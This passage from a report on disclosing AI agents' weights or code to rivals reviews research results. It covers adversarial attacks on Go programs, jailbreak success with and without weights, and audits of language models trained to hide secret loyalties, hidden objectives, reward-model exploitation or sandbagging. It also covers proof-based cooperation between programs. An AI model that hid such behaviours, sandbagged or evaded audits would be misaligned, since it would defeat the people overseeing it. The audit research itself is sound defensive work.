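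*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, again giving attackers the network's outputs but not its weights. The first was KataGo's own continued retraining. The second was an arms race in which the researchers alternately trained a victim and an attacker for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The table compares the results with the earlier attacks.

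| Victim | Positions searched per move | Attacker's training compute, as % of victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
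| After nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(The 10% for the 2022 network is a later estimate of the figure that Wang and colleagues put at 14%.)

The 91% comes from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. As KataGo searches more, this attack loses effectiveness faster than the ring attacks do. The 65% and 27% in the next two rows come from a ring attack on the same network. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero with KataGo searching 512 positions, and the second's had fallen from 65% to 3% with KataGo searching 4,096. The researchers then adapted an older ring attacker to the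 May 2024 network, using less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 75% of games.

More search helped in every case but never enough to make KataGo safe. The arms race also helped somewhat. One newly trained attacker beat the final victim 81% of the time when the victim searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The vision transformer result is weaker evidence because its attacker had more training than the victim. But most of that training went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting the attack to the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer did.

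Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack takes little computing power, but that defense is difficult because attacks have so many variations. In the arms race between attacker and defender, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

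### What access to the internal state adds

None of these attackers had the victim's weights, so the results don't show how much more harm a rival could do with them. Casper, Killian and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), using a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents and then four kinds of attacker against each. The control attacker saw only the pitch. The second also saw the probability the target gave to each possible action and the target's estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the pitch and the activations in the final layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of this.

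After 50 million timesteps of training, all three attackers with inside information outperformed the control by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.006 for the one that saw actions and estimates, and p ≤ 0.00002 for the two that saw activations). The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as the control did after 50 million.

This is one experiment in one game, and in some ways it favours the attacker. The researchers had trained the targets to act fairly predictably. The attackers also read the target's internal state at every step of the match, as well as during training. An inspector with a copy of the weights could do this only by running the copy on exactly the inputs the real agent receives. That is easy in football, where both sides see the same pitch, but a negotiating agent may have private instructions that the inspector never sees. When Casper and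 colleagues tried a related attack on a small language model, internal access sped up training but made little difference to the final result.

Weights matter more if the attacker can alter what the victim sees. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, did this to agents playing Atari games. With the weights θ, an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel of the image x affects a measure J of how far the agent strays from its preferred action y. It then moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

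η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)).

In many cases, changes too small to show up in a normal image file cut the agent's score by half or more. Without the weights, the attacker had to calculate the changes on a substitute network trained for the same game. These attacks did less damage, especially if the substitute was trained with a different method, but they still did a lot in most games. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same gap with newer methods. It attributes the gap to the substitute making decisions differently from the real network, and to the attack being fitted too closely to the substitute. A rival usually can't edit the pixels that another agent sees, but if the two negotiate in writing, the rival writes part of the other agent's input.

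### Weights or practice

The robot and Go attackers needed a great many games against a fixed opponent, and the Go attackers also needed the network's outputs. An agent that keeps its weights secret but lets anyone play against it without limit is therefore exposed to most of these attacks. Newer methods don't need the internals either. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tunes the attacker's rewards through repeated play alone.

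If the weights are secret, though, the agent's owner can control how much practice a rival gets. A rival that meets the agent only in real deals gets few games, and its losses are real. Casper and colleagues note that developers who offer a system through their own interface can usually limit how often others use it. Once a rival has the weights, that limit is gone and the owner gets no warning. The rival can also look inside the network, which made each practice game more useful in the football experiment. Tseng and colleagues note that it can even win half its games against the agent without training, by using a copy of the agent as its own player.

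Secrecy protects an agent less if a similar agent is public. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Humans who had learned the attack did much better, and also beat FineArt, whose code is not public. An agent built on a widely available model may already have lost much of the protection that secrecy would give it.

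When an agent is an ordinary program, disclosure means handing over readable source code. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four games. The models revised their programs over five rounds and saw the results after each. Each model was tested with only the rules, with the opponent's true source code, and with a reconstruction written by a language model that had watched the opponent play. All five won most often with the true code and least often with only the rules. For GPT-5, the strongest, the differences were small overall, and the early advantage shrank towards zero as it learned from the results. Weaker models kept the advantage because they learned little from practice.

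So a capable attacker can get most of the benefit of the source code from a few rounds of practice. The models had instructions to write robust programs and avoid fragile tricks, so the experiment probably understates what a rival willing to use such tricks could gain from the code. It also used the opponents whose behaviour was easiest to reconstruct, which makes the reconstructions look better than they would with other opponents.

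When both sides disclose, the effects partly cancel out. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had three models compete at Core War, a contest between small programs, and let each read its opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds and Claude in 99.3%, so reading more often didn't lead to winning more. The models in both experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the code.

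### Changing or randomising the policy after disclosure

A revealer could try to make the rival's knowledge outdated by changing its policy after disclosure. In the Go experiments, this worked well when the revealer had seen the attack and trained against it. In the arms race, each new victim that searched at least 16 positions per move usually beat every earlier attacker. But a rival that has trained in private won't show its attack until it uses it.

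Switching to a different version protects a defender much less when the defender doesn't know the attack. The attacker trained against KataGo's May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions per move. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network itself won 27%. But Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the 2022 network failed against a much earlier version, so a large enough change can help.

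Changing the policy also undermines the reason for disclosing it, since the code that the inspector read is no longer the code that runs. A revealer could avoid this by keeping the part that carries out its promise unchanged and retraining only the rest, provided the inspector can check that the two parts are separate. This separation is hard to check in a single neural network.

The simulated robots already chose their actions partly at random, but the attackers still beat them by finding situations in which they did badly on average. To be safe, the revealer needs a policy close to equilibrium, and ordinary training against copies of itself doesn't reliably produce one. Both Go papers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that approximate an equilibrium directly. One method of the second kind has worked in Stratego, a board game with far more possible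 games than Go, but neither paper tested these ideas on a Go program.

All of this evidence on adversarial policies comes from zero-sum contests. Two agents negotiating a deal also have interests in common, and a rival that wants to profit won't do damage for its own sake. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that the standard attack fails when agents share interests. In a coin-collecting game, an attacker trained only to lower the victim's score stopped collecting coins. Every victim then scored zero, so the researchers learned nothing about the victims' weaknesses. They then required attackers to act as a player pursuing its own interests rationally might. These attackers found real weaknesses, and victims trained against them resisted the same kind of attack well.

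## Whether disclosed weights help an attacker more than a verifier

An agent discloses its weights so that an inspector can check a promise, but the inspector can also search them for weaknesses. Disclosure therefore makes sense only if the weights help with checking enough to justify this risk. The evidence so far suggests that a neural network's weights help attackers moderately and verifiers only a little. Whoever receives the weights can also run a copy of the agent.

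### One failure against every input

An attacker needs to find only one input that leads the agent into an exploitable mistake, while a verifier needs to know that the agent will keep the agreement on every input. The attacker can confirm that an attack works by running the agent on that input. But a verifier that tries a million inputs and finds no breach still doesn't know what the agent will do on the next one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

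Repeated tries also favour the attacker. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. After 90 tries, it has about a 60% chance of having worked at least once. By the same arithmetic, an agent that breaks its word on 1% of inputs has about a 40% chance of passing a verifier's 90 random tests. If the agent breaks its word on only one input in a million, the verifier needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If a dishonest revealer has made the agent break its word only in response to one particular phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

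Both attackers and verifiers can search for failures more effectively with the weights than by blind testing. The weights let either side calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output, and use them to guide the search. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of this. Such attacks use many queries to estimate the gradients that the weights would give directly, or they rely on a substitute model, as in the Atari experiments. A verifier can run the same search as an attacker, but if it finds nothing, it learns only that this search failed. It gets somewhat better evidence by altering the network's internal activations instead of its input. This attack is easier because it can use activations that no real input would produce, so a network that withstands it is probably more robust.

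Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the network. Casper and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A verifier can use retraining to reveal hidden abilities. An attacker's retraining changes only its own copy, not the agent it faces.

Reading a model's internal states suits a verifier best, because it can give evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Testing can reveal cases of flattery. But if the verifier finds that nothing in the model's internal states distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it has much better reason to think the model cannot tailor its answers to them than if tests had simply found no flattery.

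### What Rice's theorem rules out

A verifier wouldn't need tests if it could prove from the code that the agent never breaks the agreement. However, by Rice's theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) presents, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever breaks the agreement. Suppose a checker could. Take any program M and any input i, and write a new program that first runs M on i and then, if M finishes, breaks the agreement. The new program breaks the agreement exactly when M finishes on i, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses this kind of reduction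 for AI models.

The difficulty falls on the verifier. An attacker can run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and will eventually find a breach if one exists. If there is no breach, a verifier that follows the same procedure will never finish. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this asymmetry from a program's outputs to its observable behaviour, including operations it carries out along the way.

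Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its text is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can always determine. CliqueBot's test for identical text likewise always gives an answer.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a verifier from proving something about one particular program, especially if the author wrote it to be easy to check. Nor does it apply to a network that takes inputs of a fixed length and always finishes, because a verifier could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 pieces. A verifier that understood the network's internal workings wouldn't have to try them all, but when Casper and colleagues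 wrote in 2024, researchers had thoroughly analyzed only networks doing simple tasks. An agent that can also use tools, keep notes and run for as long as it likes is closer to a general program, so the theorem becomes relevant again.

### Attacks on language models with and without the weights

Most measurements on language models concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are an imperfect stand-in for a rival's attempts to talk a negotiating agent out of its instructions.

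The broadest comparison comes from *SoK* by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), which reviews 272 papers on prompt attacks and defences. They ran the same 16 attacks on eleven models, using 100 harmful requests. None of the attacks needs access to weights. They only queried six of the models, and ran the other five locally with full access to the weights. A language model judged the answers.

| Share of requests | Models queried only | Models run locally |
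|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Safe answer that the attack turned harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer that the attack turned safe | 4.2% | 20.3% |

The attacks succeeded more often on the local models, mainly because those models gave more harmful answers to begin with. The attacks turned nearly the same share of answers from safe to harmful in both groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The last row looks odd because some of the local models couldn't understand a request once the attack had rewritten it. Hong and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to access alone, because the two groups of models also differ in size, safety training and serving policy.

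Comparing attacks on the same models comes closer to isolating the effect of access. Hong and colleagues also tested the five local models with four attacks that need the weights. Averaged across the models, these succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the attacks that don't need the weights. On four of the models, the best attack with weights beat the best attack without them by 1 to 11 percentage points. On the fifth, it did 19 points worse.

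So the weights added little here, but the best attack without them already succeeded on 71% to 97% of requests, depending on the model, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2, a closed model, was much harder to attack. The 16 attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on average, although one reached 41.8%. The researchers couldn't run attacks that need weights on GPT-5.2, so the experiment doesn't show how much weights add against a well-defended model, whose owner has the most to lose by disclosing its weights.

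Attack success rates depend heavily on how answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which the model has little training data. It succeeded 96% of the time if they counted any answer without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time if a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without using any attack. Under the stricter judge, it gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. When they sent each request 100 times, it gave at least one answer judged harmful for half of the requests, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. A rival with the weights can make these repeated tries in private and for little money.

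### When the base model is exposed

Many agents are adapted versions of a public base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this exposes them to an attacker who has the base model's weights but can't query the derived model. They took eight base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained five derived models from each, for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The table averages their results for 100 harmful requests over the eight model families.

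| What the attacker uses | Average success on the derived models |
|---|---|
| The derived model's own weights, two established methods | 50% and 60% |
| Only the base model's weights, the same two methods | 22% and 37% |
| Only the base model's weights, a new method built for this purpose | 76% |
| No knowledge of which base model the target came from, four methods | 6% to 17% |

The first two rows are the best available measurement of what a revealer loses by disclosing its own weights when its base model is public. With the same attack method, access to the target's weights roughly doubled success in one case and raised it by about 60% in the other. But a better method achieved more with the base model alone than the established methods did with the target's weights.

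The new method succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the model family, while the methods in the last row succeeded 0% to 40.2% of the time. The 40.2% is misleading because that method happened to use Llama 2, the base of the models it was attacking. Without that case, the highest success rate for those methods is 25.4%. The new method often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the attacker used the wrong base model, so public models that are only broadly similar to an agent can expose it.

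Tan and colleagues also propose a defence. Before adapting the base model, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales its weights without changing its outputs. On four families, this cut the new method's success from 67–89% to 18–31%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change that doesn't alter what the base model computes, and other researchers should check it. The defence depends on keeping the rearrangement secret, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected model's weights could approximately recover it. A revealer that discloses its weights may therefore lose this protection too.

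### Audits with and without the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss important failures. They have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends this query-only, or black-box, testing as the minimum for an informative audit, since it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it shows this only for the inputs the auditor tries, and a dishonest revealer would hide a breach among the others.

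Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with this kind of hidden breach. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users whose views met a certain condition. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the condition. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model. A negotiating agent with a hidden clause in its owner's favour could presumably pass the same tests.

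Lamerton and Roger didn't test whether access to the weights would have helped. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did in *AuditBench*, the largest such comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and to deny it. A language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and did not need the investigated model's internal states.

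Tools that read or altered the internal states did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confession. The models hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from examples and then received this stronger training. On these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. A revealer that wanted to cheat would choose the training method that is hardest to audit, so these models are probably the best guide to what a rival would face.

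Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often used its tools badly or followed false leads from them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might benefit more from internal access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from retraining in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another tried to identify which ones were. After 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal states, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing at random.

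Retraining worked much better as a cure for sandbagging than as a test for it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is acceptable for a developer, which can use the retrained model. But an inspector that retrains a rival's model fixes only its own copy, and the rival keeps using the original.

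Training data may help a verifier more than weights do. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model had learned from invented research documents that the software scoring its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. In later versions of the game, AI agents did the auditing, and their success depended on access to the training data. Agents that could search the right part of the data often found the invented documents almost immediately.

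To find the objective without the training data, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description scored well if it preserved enough information for the reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents with this tool uncovered the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is the clearest gain from internal access in any of these audits, but the agents still failed more than four times out of five.

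The descriptions also contain invented details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved the tool's results on auditing tests, but found that longer training can make some of those results worse. It isn't always clear that such tools read anything hidden. On some of the tests in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model given only the input text did at least as well as methods that read the activations.

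*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that find planted behaviours may miss those that arise naturally. This limitation matters less between rivals, since an agent that cheats when revealing its weights would plant the behaviour deliberately. But even an inspector with all the weights may be unable to detect some planted behaviours.

### Copying the agent

Disclosing weights can hurt an agent's owner even if the rival finds no flaw in them, because the rival can copy them. Suppose an agent forecasts prices so well that it earns its owner $1 million a year at a rival's expense. If the owner gives the rival the weights to prove that the agent keeps its agreements, the rival can then make the same forecasts. The rival can also retrain its copy to remove restrictions that the developer built in.

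A developer can let an auditor verify a model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues list gradient-based attacks, studies of internal states and retraining as possible with de facto white-box access, where the auditor runs its analyses on the developer's servers. Only copying the weights requires full white-box access. An interface for such audits is hard to design, though, because some intermediate results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights.

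Like Charnock and colleagues, Casper and colleagues think safeguards can make leaks by professional auditors unlikely. They point to nuclear inspectors, who work inside the facilities they inspect. But a rival that works on the revealer's servers has to trust that those servers hold the weights of the agent the revealer will use.

### When disclosure would favour the verifier

Attack rates count requests and audit rates count investigations, so they can't be compared directly, but an attacker can make better use of an unreliable method than a verifier can. An attacker whose method works a third of the time can try it on its copy first and use only the attempts that succeed, while a verifier that finds a hidden clause a third of the time can't safely sign a contract just because an audit found nothing. Disclosure also lets the rival copy the network, which is a certain loss, so a revealer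 with a valuable neural network would usually be unwise to give its weights to a rival.

Disclosed weights are more useful to a verifier that doesn't need to know how the agent responds to every input. If the agreement depends on a single decision, and the verifier knows exactly what input the agent will receive, it can run its copy on that input and see the answer, as Alice's programmer did in the trust game. The weights are ideal for this, provided that the verifier also has the agent's instructions and any random draws. An agreement that lasts for years involves inputs that nobody can foresee, so the verifier can't check all of the agent's decisions in advance this way.

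A verifier also doesn't need complete assurance if each failure costs little. If an agent makes thousands of $10 trades and cheats on one in a thousand, its partner loses at most a cent per trade on average. About 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of catching an agent that cheats this often, as long as it can't tell tests from real trades. These tests need only black-box access, which is a reason to disclose less.

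The revealer can make verification easier by putting its promise in a small, separate program. If the program only decides whether to deliver one of 50 goods at a whole-dollar price from $1 to $1,000, it has 50,000 possible inputs, and an inspector can check them all. But this check also reveals the lowest price the revealer will accept for each good, so the revealer should keep its pricing in a different program and disclose only the part that carries out an agreed deal. It would then have to prove that the rest of the agent can't override that part.

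Finally, disclosing weights reveals little new if the agent is a lightly adapted version of a public model. A rival can already copy most of the agent's abilities, and the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that it can already find many of the agent's weaknesses. Disclosure then mainly reveals what the adaptation added, but that may include the limits and priorities the agent most wants to hide in a negotiation.

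## When one agent reads code better than the other

Two agents that exchange code get equal access to each other, but one may be far better at using it. Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent swaps code with a large supplier's sales agent. The supplier has its best models study the firm's code for a week and learns the highest price the firm will pay. The firm's agent follows a few hundred lines of the supplier's code and can't tell what the rest does. The firm has given away its highest price and still doesn't know whether the supplier will keep its promises. In the trust game, Alice could buy the skill she lacked for $7,000, but some agents can't afford it.

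### Cooperating only on proof

A simple way to model reading skill is to let programs search for proofs about each other. Critch and colleagues study a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot reads the opponent's code and searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The larger k is, the better DupocBot reads.

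No opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, however large the opponent's budget is. DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both copies would defect.

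The two copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "both copies cooperate". If P has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). So a proof that both copies cooperate exists, and if k is large enough, both copies find it.

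The proof that both copies cooperate uses a sentence S that refers to itself. S states "if S has a proof, both copies cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can prove what S states, and it can also prove that S has a proof. Together these give a proof that both copies cooperate, so they do. This shows that if S has a proof, both copies cooperate, which is exactly what S states. The argument is therefore a proof of S, so both copies cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* turns this into a theorem about limited budgets by tracking the length of each step.

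Levine lists the size of k that two copies need as an open problem. DupocBot would also be very slow to run, because it tries every string, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved computer-checked theorems about what such programs do instead of running them.

### What a weak reader can do

The 2016 paper on Löb's theorem proves that programs like DupocBot cooperate even with different budgets, provided both budgets exceed some threshold and each program's limit on proof length increases with the length of its opponent's code. The limit has to increase because each program's code includes its budget, so a larger budget makes the code slightly longer (a budget of a trillion takes 40 binary digits). Above the threshold, a rival with a million times DupocBot's budget gains nothing in this game from its extra skill.

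Below the threshold, a weak reader can't prove anything useful about its rival and has to use a default move. If that move is to defect, a strong DupocBot will find no proof that the weak reader cooperates, so it will defect too. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 1 instead of 3.

Critch and colleagues also study CupodBot, which has the other default and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to 10 symbols, CupodBot cooperates even with a program whose only instruction is to defect, because the proof doesn't fit. It finds the proof and defects when the limit is a billion symbols.

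A weak reader can gain by trusting every rival if enough of them are honest. Suppose a fraction p of strong readers use DupocBot and the rest always defect. A weak reader that always cooperates earns 3 from each DupocBot, which cooperates because it can prove that the weak reader will, and nothing from the others. Its average is 3p, so if p is above one third, it earns more than the 1 it would get by defecting. But a strong reader that sees blind trust in the code can earn 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. If many switch to defecting, the weak reader has to stop trusting and everyone earns 1. A strong agent that wants to make deals therefore has a reason to make its own code easy to read.

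Trust is a poor default even between equally skilled readers. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whenever the two meet with equal budgets. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program turns it into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

Agents that get better at reading each other's code can even stop cooperating. Two CupodBots with budgets of 10 symbols cooperate, because neither can prove anything about the other. With large enough budgets they defect, which follows from Löb's theorem by the same argument that shows two DupocBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues recommend that organisations consider switching from CupodBot's kind of policy to DupocBot's before they reveal their inner workings.

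A weak reader can also act on partial confidence instead of requiring proof or trusting blindly. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that cooperate if they are confident enough that the opponent is one they would cooperate with. When programs required 50% confidence, full cooperation became possible once they had 14% of the information needed to identify the opponent exactly. At 80% confidence they needed 48% of it, and at 100% they needed all of it. These figures are for information about how programs behave; information about their text gave a lower threshold at 50% confidence. A program that accepts less than full confidence can end up cooperating with a defector, which DupocBot never does.

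### Code that defeats the reader

Code can be too hard to analyse even for a reader with a large budget. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot defects against an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even if that opponent would cooperate. When the opponent does cooperate, DupocBot earns 5 and the opponent earns nothing. Complex code can therefore lower an agent's payoff when it deals with a cautious reader.

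Short programs can also be hard to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if the search fails. DupocBot can cooperate with this program only if it proves, within its own budget, that the search will fail. That proof can be longer than any proof the search covers.

Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this. Whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs against CupodBot depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

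Even experts can misread programs of this kind. In a 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program of roughly six lines that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget it defects against everyone. If the program defects, the statement is automatically true, because its "if" part is false. A proof that the program will defect would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. A rival that had spotted the error sooner would have understood the program better than its designers did.

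### When the weaker player gains

The simpler player is sometimes better off because it is easy to predict. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning power and one that must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton it might face. But if the stronger player is sure to adapt, the weaker one can pick an automaton to which the best reply is a concession.

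In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine with just five states can average 4 per round against a rival that plays its best reply. The machine alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the rival cooperates. If the rival defects, the machine defects until the rival has cooperated three times, and then starts again. A rival that always cooperates earns 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. If it defects each time the machine cooperates, it earns 5 followed by three zeros, an average of 1.25. If it always defects, it earns 1 per round in the long run. Its best reply is therefore to always cooperate.

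Gilboa and Samet's result covers only connected automata, which can get from any state to any other. Such a machine can't punish a single early move forever, so the stronger player can safely experiment until it has identified its opponent's machine. The stronger player doesn't have to experiment if it can read the machine's code.

The weaker player loses this advantage if the stronger one can also commit in advance, for example to refusing anything worse than an even split. But that commitment deters only a player that can understand it, so an agent that can't read its rival's code may be harder to pressure, as long as the rival knows it can't.

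In a zero-sum game, being predictable only hurts a player. Gilboa and Samet prove that in such a game, the stronger player can push the weaker player's long-run payoff down to its guaranteed minimum, whichever finite automaton the weaker player uses. In matching pennies, the weaker player loses nearly every round.

### How much stronger a rival must be

Real rivals don't have unlimited reasoning power. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asks how many states one machine needs to beat another in a repeated zero-sum game when both are finite automata. In one of the paper's constructions, the larger machine works out from its opponent's moves which automaton it is facing, then plays the best reply. This takes an enormous number of states, because the machine has to be ready for every automaton of the smaller size. If the smaller machine has n states and a choice of a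 actions, and the larger has a choice of b actions, the construction uses about

n² · aⁿ · n^(bn)

states. For matching pennies against a 10-state machine, that is about 10²⁵.

*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) presents a method for this game that needs far fewer states. A machine with roughly 2ⁿ states, times a polynomial in n, can win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state machine, and no method can do this with many fewer than 2ⁿ states. For 100-state opponents, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

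Ben-Porath's main theorem is that a less than exponential advantage in size is worth almost nothing in the long run. If the larger machine has Q(n) states and ln Q(n)/n tends to zero, as it does when Q(n) is any polynomial, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the one-shot game. In matching pennies, the players then break even. The smaller player protects itself by drawing a random list of n moves before the game and repeating it. The larger machine begins each pass through the list in one of its Q(n) states. From any given state, its chance of doing noticeably better than average shrinks exponentially as n grows. The sum of these chances over all Q(n) states still tends to zero unless Q(n) also grows exponentially.

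This defence fails if the rival sees the list. Ben-Porath also shows that if the larger player knows which n-state machine it faces, it needs only n states to hold that machine's payoff to the least the machine can guarantee itself. In matching pennies, a rival needs about 10³⁰ states to be ready for every 100-state machine, but only 100 if it has read the machine's code. So disclosure can give a modestly stronger rival an advantage it could not have gained otherwise. The smaller player can avoid this by drawing the list in private after it discloses its code.

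The number of states measures memory, which is only part of skill. Ben-Porath assumes each player can choose freely among all the strategies its machines could carry out. In practice, a weak agent might also choose badly, and a stronger rival could then beat it with far fewer states than one would expect from these theorems.
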